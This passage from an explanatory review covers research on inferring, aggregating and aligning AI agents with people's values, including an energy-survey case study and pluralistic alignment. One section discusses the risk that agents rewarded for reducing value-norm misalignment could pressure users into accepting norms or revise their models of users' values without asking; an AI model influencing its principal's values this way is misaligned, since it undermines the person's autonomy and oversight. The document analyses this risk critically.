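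If Amber revises her ranking after a conversation with her agent, the new ranking alone is not enough to tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or had the kind of temporary influence described earlier.

Questions also take up people's time, so the group tested whether an agent should first question the participants whose choices and motivations conflict most. It measured conflict as the Kemeny distance between the rankings from methods C and M. This distance adds 2 for every pair of values that the two rankings put in opposite order, and 1 for every pair tied in only one of them. With five values, the maximum is 20.

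The researchers simulated the process with a Dutch version of BERT. They first trained it on the motivations of 10% of the available participants, then repeatedly added the motivations of the 39 participants with the largest distances. They used the annotators' existing labels in place of the participants' answers. This strategy did no better than picking participants at random at improving either the classifier or the estimated rankings. It also did not clearly beat a standard technique that selects the texts the classifier is least certain about.

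The participant in the worked example helps to explain why. This person wrote only one motivation, which names only leadership, so method M ranks leadership first and ties the other four values. The distance from the method C ranking is 12. Half of that reflects a real conflict, because method C ranks leadership fourth. The other half comes from the ties, which exist only because the participant wrote so little. The strategy tended to select people who had written fewer motivations than average, which gave the classifier less to learn from.

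No real participants answered questions in the experiment, so it could not show whether being asked helps people reflect. That is now the more important issue, because current language models can classify values without this kind of training. The main reasons to question people are now to correct the estimate and to let them reconsider.

### Learning from behaviour instead

Inverse reinforcement learning uses a person's behaviour, without needing questions or written reasons. An algorithm searches for a reward function, a way of scoring actions, that would make the observed behaviour the best available. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used a version of this method to learn the weights that simulated agents gave to different values.

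In a firefighting simulation with two values, professionalism and proximity, the method recovered the weights almost exactly. In a second simulation, agents drove through a network based on Shanghai's roads and weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced their routes perfectly but sometimes got the weights wrong. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency. The method estimated 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

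The error arose because faster roads also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The error is harmless while the agent only has to copy the driver's choices on those roads. It would matter if the agent reported the driver's priorities to a city planner, or if electric cars weakened the link between speed and fuel use. A written reason such as "I want to get home sooner" could show whether the driver chose a route for speed or to save fuel.

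The Delft group takes a more general objection from a 2018 paper by Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong, who argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how rationally they pursue it. A driver who always takes a slow road may enjoy the view or may be bad at planning, and both explanations fit every trip. To choose between them, an observer has to assume something about how the driver makes decisions. The simulations avoided this problem because their agents always chose the best route by their own values. The Delft group's approach must also make an assumption, that people act for the reasons they state.

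One clear advantage of learning from behaviour is that it produces weights, whereas the Delft methods produce only a ranking. The driver in the earlier example ranked efficiency above sustainability on every trip but changed routes when the weights changed, so an agent given only the ranking could not have determined which route to take. The scores in *U* cannot serve as weights, because they depend partly on how many options the matrix happens to link to each value.

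## When stakeholders disagree: aggregation, norms and pluralistic alignment

An agent cannot work out how to treat everyone else from one person's values, even if it ranks those values accurately. Murukannaiah, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *New Foundations of Ethical Multiagent Systems*, call ethics "inherently a multiagent concern", because it combines one party's concern for another with a notion of justice. They object that AI ethics had focused on single agents, such as a self-driving car facing a hypothetical dilemma or an algorithm making biased decisions.

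Murukannaiah and his colleagues describe a society of principals and agents. Principals are the people and organisations that make decisions in the system, and agents act for them. Other stakeholders have an interest in the system but don't make decisions in it. In a hospital transfer, for example, the nurse and the physician are principals, but the patient usually is not. In another example, an agent sets a phone's ringer volume. If the agent always puts safety above privacy, the phone will ring loudly for a family call even during a meeting. This breaks a norm, and the people nearby may object, however well the agent has understood its user.

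The paper uses the term "ethical posture" for how an agent, or a whole system, takes different people's value preferences into account. A utilitarian system maximises total welfare, while an egalitarian one minimises disparities between stakeholders. The paper is a research agenda and does not settle how to calculate total welfare or disparities.

### Combining three people's priorities

Suppose three people need a common rule, and each gives freedom a weight between 0 and 1. Anna gives it 0.9, Bram 0.8 and Chris 0.1. One way to combine the weights is to choose the number with the smallest total distance from all three. That number is 0.8, which is 0.1 from Anna's weight, equal to Bram's and 0.7 from Chris's. Another way is to minimize the largest distance. That gives 0.5, halfway between Anna's weight and Chris's, and nobody is more than 0.4 away. This result is closer to Chris's weight,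 but the total distance rises from 0.8 to 1.1.

The majority result doesn't reflect how strongly Chris disagrees, since it would be 0.8 for any weight Chris gave below 0.8. The egalitarian result does, but it rewards exaggeration. If Chris reports 0.0 instead of 0.1, the egalitarian result moves from 0.5 to 0.45, closer to what Chris really wants. Anna could restore 0.5 by reporting 1.0, but the agent would then be using two false reports.

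Liscio and colleagues raised this worry in 2023, noting that a single misreport can significantly change an egalitarian consensus. They call for mechanisms that encourage truthful reporting and for tests of how well value inference works as the number of dishonest participants varies.

### One consensus for the energy survey

Murukannaiah is a co-author of a method that covers both ways of combining priorities and the range between them. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, look for the consensus ranking that minimises

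*U*ₚ = [ Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢ · |*R*ᵢ[*j*] − *R*ₛ[*j*]|ᵖ ]^(1/*p*).

Here *R*ᵢ[*j*] is the position that person *i* gives value *j*, *R*ₛ[*j*] is its position in the consensus, and *w*ᵢ is the person's influence. The number *p* sets how much large disagreements count. With *p* = 1 the formula minimises total distance, and as *p* approaches infinity it minimises the largest distance. With *p* = 2 the consensus is the ordinary average, which would be 0.6 in the example.

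The method also combines people's interpretations of values, meaning their views of which options serve which value. Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate how interpretations can differ using the example of funerals, where Western mourners may show respect by wearing black and Asian mourners by wearing white.

Liscio applied the ranking formula to the value systems estimated from the Dutch energy survey. The table shows each value's consensus position, where 1 would be the top priority.

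| *p* | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (majority) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 (average) | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ (egalitarian) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus is a five-way tie, which gives the municipality no guidance on what to do. Such a tie is likely in any large survey. If one person ranks a value first and another ranks it last, the midpoint is third place, and among hundreds of people every value will probably receive both rankings. For the same reason, one more exaggerated ranking would hardly have changed the result, so misreporting is mainly a concern in small groups and groups that mostly agree.

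Liscio also calculated the value of *p* at which the consensus is equally far from the majority and egalitarian results, which is about 3 for this survey. A decision-maker can use this value to see which result a given *p* leans towards, but it depends on the data and does not show which *p* is fair. Someone has to choose *p*, and Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that the people concerned may disagree about that as well. They suggest calculating the consensus under several principles.

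Cost-effectiveness ranks first or ties for first at every *p*. This may be partly because the initial matrix used in the estimation step linked cost-effectiveness to all six policy options. Errors in estimation carry over into the group's result when the values are aggregated.

### Several agreements instead of one

In the example, a weight of 0.5 matches nobody's view. Liscio and colleagues argued in 2023 that when people cluster around different priorities, we must consider several consensus value systems, because a single one may not represent anyone.

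In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) tested a method of this kind on the energy survey. An agent represents each participant and starts from that person's estimated value system, with a limit on how far it will concede. Two agents form a link if the distance between their positions is below both their limits. Each agent then moves step by step towards the agents it is linked to, but is also pulled back towards its own starting point. Links break when positions drift too far apart, and new links can form. Agents that remain connected settle on a shared value system.

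The penalty for changing a person's rating of an option is larger for values they care about more. If someone gives safety a weight of 0.6, changing their safety rating by one point adds a penalty of 1/(1 − 0.6)², or 6.25. If the weight is 0.3, the penalty is about 2.04.

With the strictest limits, the 876 participants formed 45 groups, one large and many with a single person. Looser limits produced 8 groups, then 3, then 1. The researchers preferred the 8 groups, which matched people's own value systems nearly as well as the 45 did. The average distance between the weights of people in the same group was 0.08, compared with 0.25 when everyone was in one group. The groups also wanted different policies, with one ranking becoming a major energy supplier first and another ranking it last.

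Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report that their agreements suited most participants better than the single consensus of Lera-Leri and colleagues. This is almost inevitable, because a small group of similar people is easier to represent than a whole municipality. Nobody asked the participants how far they would concede, which is a more serious limitation. The researchers instead set the same limits for everyone, based on the distances between participants.

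A municipality adopting a single energy policy would still have to choose among eight agreements. The researchers suggest different policies for different areas, if the groups turn out to be geographically concentrated. Several agreements are easier to use when an agent, such as a personal assistant, can serve each group separately.

The researchers also suggest using the groups to target electoral campaigns, a political use that carries risks. Liscio warns that an illiberal government could use value inference to identify repressed minorities. He suggests rules that keep each person's value system with that person's agent and let the authorities see only aggregates. These rules protect people in small groups less, because the aggregate of a one-person group is that person's value system.

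### Changing the norms or changing the values

A group that has combined its priorities still needs rules of conduct. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), which Murukannaiah co-wrote, is about how a society's norms and its members' values can stay aligned. The paper defines value-norm equilibrium as the state in which the two align, so that members can follow the norms and their own values at once. Ajmeri and colleagues do not expect a perfect or permanent fit, since people come and go and both norms and priorities change. They write that near-equilibrium may be enough and that some disobedience may be desirable.

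A society can move closer to equilibrium through norm revision, in which the organisation changes its rules, or through value reflection, in which members reconsider how they rank their values or notice a priority they had overlooked. In one of the paper's examples of misalignment, a lung patient works with people who do not wear masks. The employer could require masks, or the colleagues could reconsider how much they value other people's safety. But the patient could also come under pressure to care less about their own health. That would reduce the misalignment too, and the definition of equilibrium does not rule it out.

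The paper describes values as "generally viewed as universal", with only their relative importance varying between people, whereas the Delft group's earlier papers argued that values should be defined within each context. This is probably not a change of position, since the phrase follows a reference to Schwartz and reports a common view without defending it. Murukannaiah is also only one of seven authors, and Liscio is not among them. Still, a framework in which only priorities vary is closer to the Madrid group's design, which has shared meanings and personal weights, than to the Delft group's.

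The more important difference is that Ajmeri and colleagues write of "influencing the values" of a society's members, while the earlier papers aimed to find out what those values were. Their reason is that if only the norms change, an organisation has to keep adjusting them to passing or idiosyncratic demands. They also argue that if members never reconsider their priorities, persistent conflicts lead to increasingly rigid or complicated norms.

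This partly continues the earlier position, since the 2023 paper already proposed that agents prompt reflection and discussion. One of the propositions that Liscio attached to his dissertation is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. If so, an agent cannot simply discover an existing ranking, and its questions may help shape the answers.

In the 2023 example, the agent can succeed even if Amber's priorities still differ from society's after it has helped her examine them. The 2026 paper instead treats less misalignment as success, and proposes that organisations and people's agents build misalignment scores into the objectives they optimise. An agent with such an objective scores better whenever its user comes to accept the norms, whether through reflection or pressure.

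Ajmeri and colleagues recognise the danger. They want reflection to be transparent, open to audit and under human control, "without undermining autonomy and pluralism". They also call for measures that separate willing compliance from fear of punishment. But they say an agent should query its principal "when necessary", which could let it revise its model of that person's values without asking. The 2023 paper was stricter and ruled out fully automatic adjustments to value inference. The newer proposal would fit that position better if agents could prompt reflection but were not rewarded for the direction in which a person's values changed.

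### Three kinds of pluralistic alignment

Other researchers approach disagreement through the behaviour of language models. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents the range of reasonable answers.
- A steerably pluralistic model can answer from a particular perspective on request.
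- A distributionally pluralistic model gives different answers in the proportions found in a given population.

Suppose 70% of a city's residents want masks to be compulsory on buses and 30% do not. If a user asked whether masks should be compulsory, an Overton model would present both positions. A steerable model would give an answer that puts freedom first if the user requested one. A distributional model would answer yes about 70% of the time.

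Lera-Leri and colleagues also call their problem "pluralistic value alignment", meaning aligning AI with a set of diverse individual value systems. The term comes up earlier in the title of a precursor, *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), which Murukannaiah did not co-write. The journal accepted the 2024 paper before Sorensen and colleagues presented their three kinds at a conference. Lera-Leri and colleagues do not place their method among those kinds, so any match is an interpretation.

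An agent that represents one person's value system is closest to the steerable kind. Dobrinoiu and colleagues ran a small test of this ability by having a model predict how individual annotators would read a text. The distributional kind resembles Liscio's proposal that language models learn the spread of people's interpretations of values instead of a majority label. Axies aims to produce a list of values that includes rare concerns, which could help determine which positions an Overton model should cover.

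The aggregation method of Lera-Leri and colleagues fits none of the three kinds. It combines many value systems into one, which is an average when *p* = 2. The 2023 argument for several consensuses is more clearly pluralistic. Part of that argument, as in Sorensen and colleagues' work, is that a single averaged set of values can fail to represent people.

Before any of this, the Delft approach requires finding the list of values for each context. In the bus example, a model could reproduce the 70–30 split perfectly without showing that some opponents worry about cost and others about freedom. A policy maker who knew these reasons might satisfy those worried about cost by handing out free masks.

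### Contexts that nobody has surveyed

The same step is difficult for general-purpose models. A municipality can run a consultation on energy policy, but a chatbot may get questions about a family inheritance, a school rule and a medical choice within an hour, and nobody will have collected opinions and drawn up a list of values for each.

Liscio replies that researchers could use Axies to build a database linking values to contexts, and an agent could then select the values for its situation. He calls this only a starting point, because the people concerned may not share the listed values. He adds that an agent would need to notice when the context has changed, and cites ClarifyDelphi, a system that learns to ask about missing circumstances before judging whether an action is moral. Following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, he also suggests building agents that are uncertain about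 what people want and consult them when an action might cause harm.

The Delft group's own results suggest caution about the database, since neither of the group's lists beat Schwartz's general values outside the context it was made for. A safer version would start from general values, switch to a specific list only when the context clearly matches, and ask when unsure.

Asking works best with the person using the agent. Someone who wants help writing a difficult email to a colleague can explain their own priorities, but the colleague is not in the conversation. Murukannaiah and colleagues proposed in 2020 that agents also learn from how other people respond to their actions, including through approval and sanctions. The colleague would then have some influence on the agent, but only after receiving the email.
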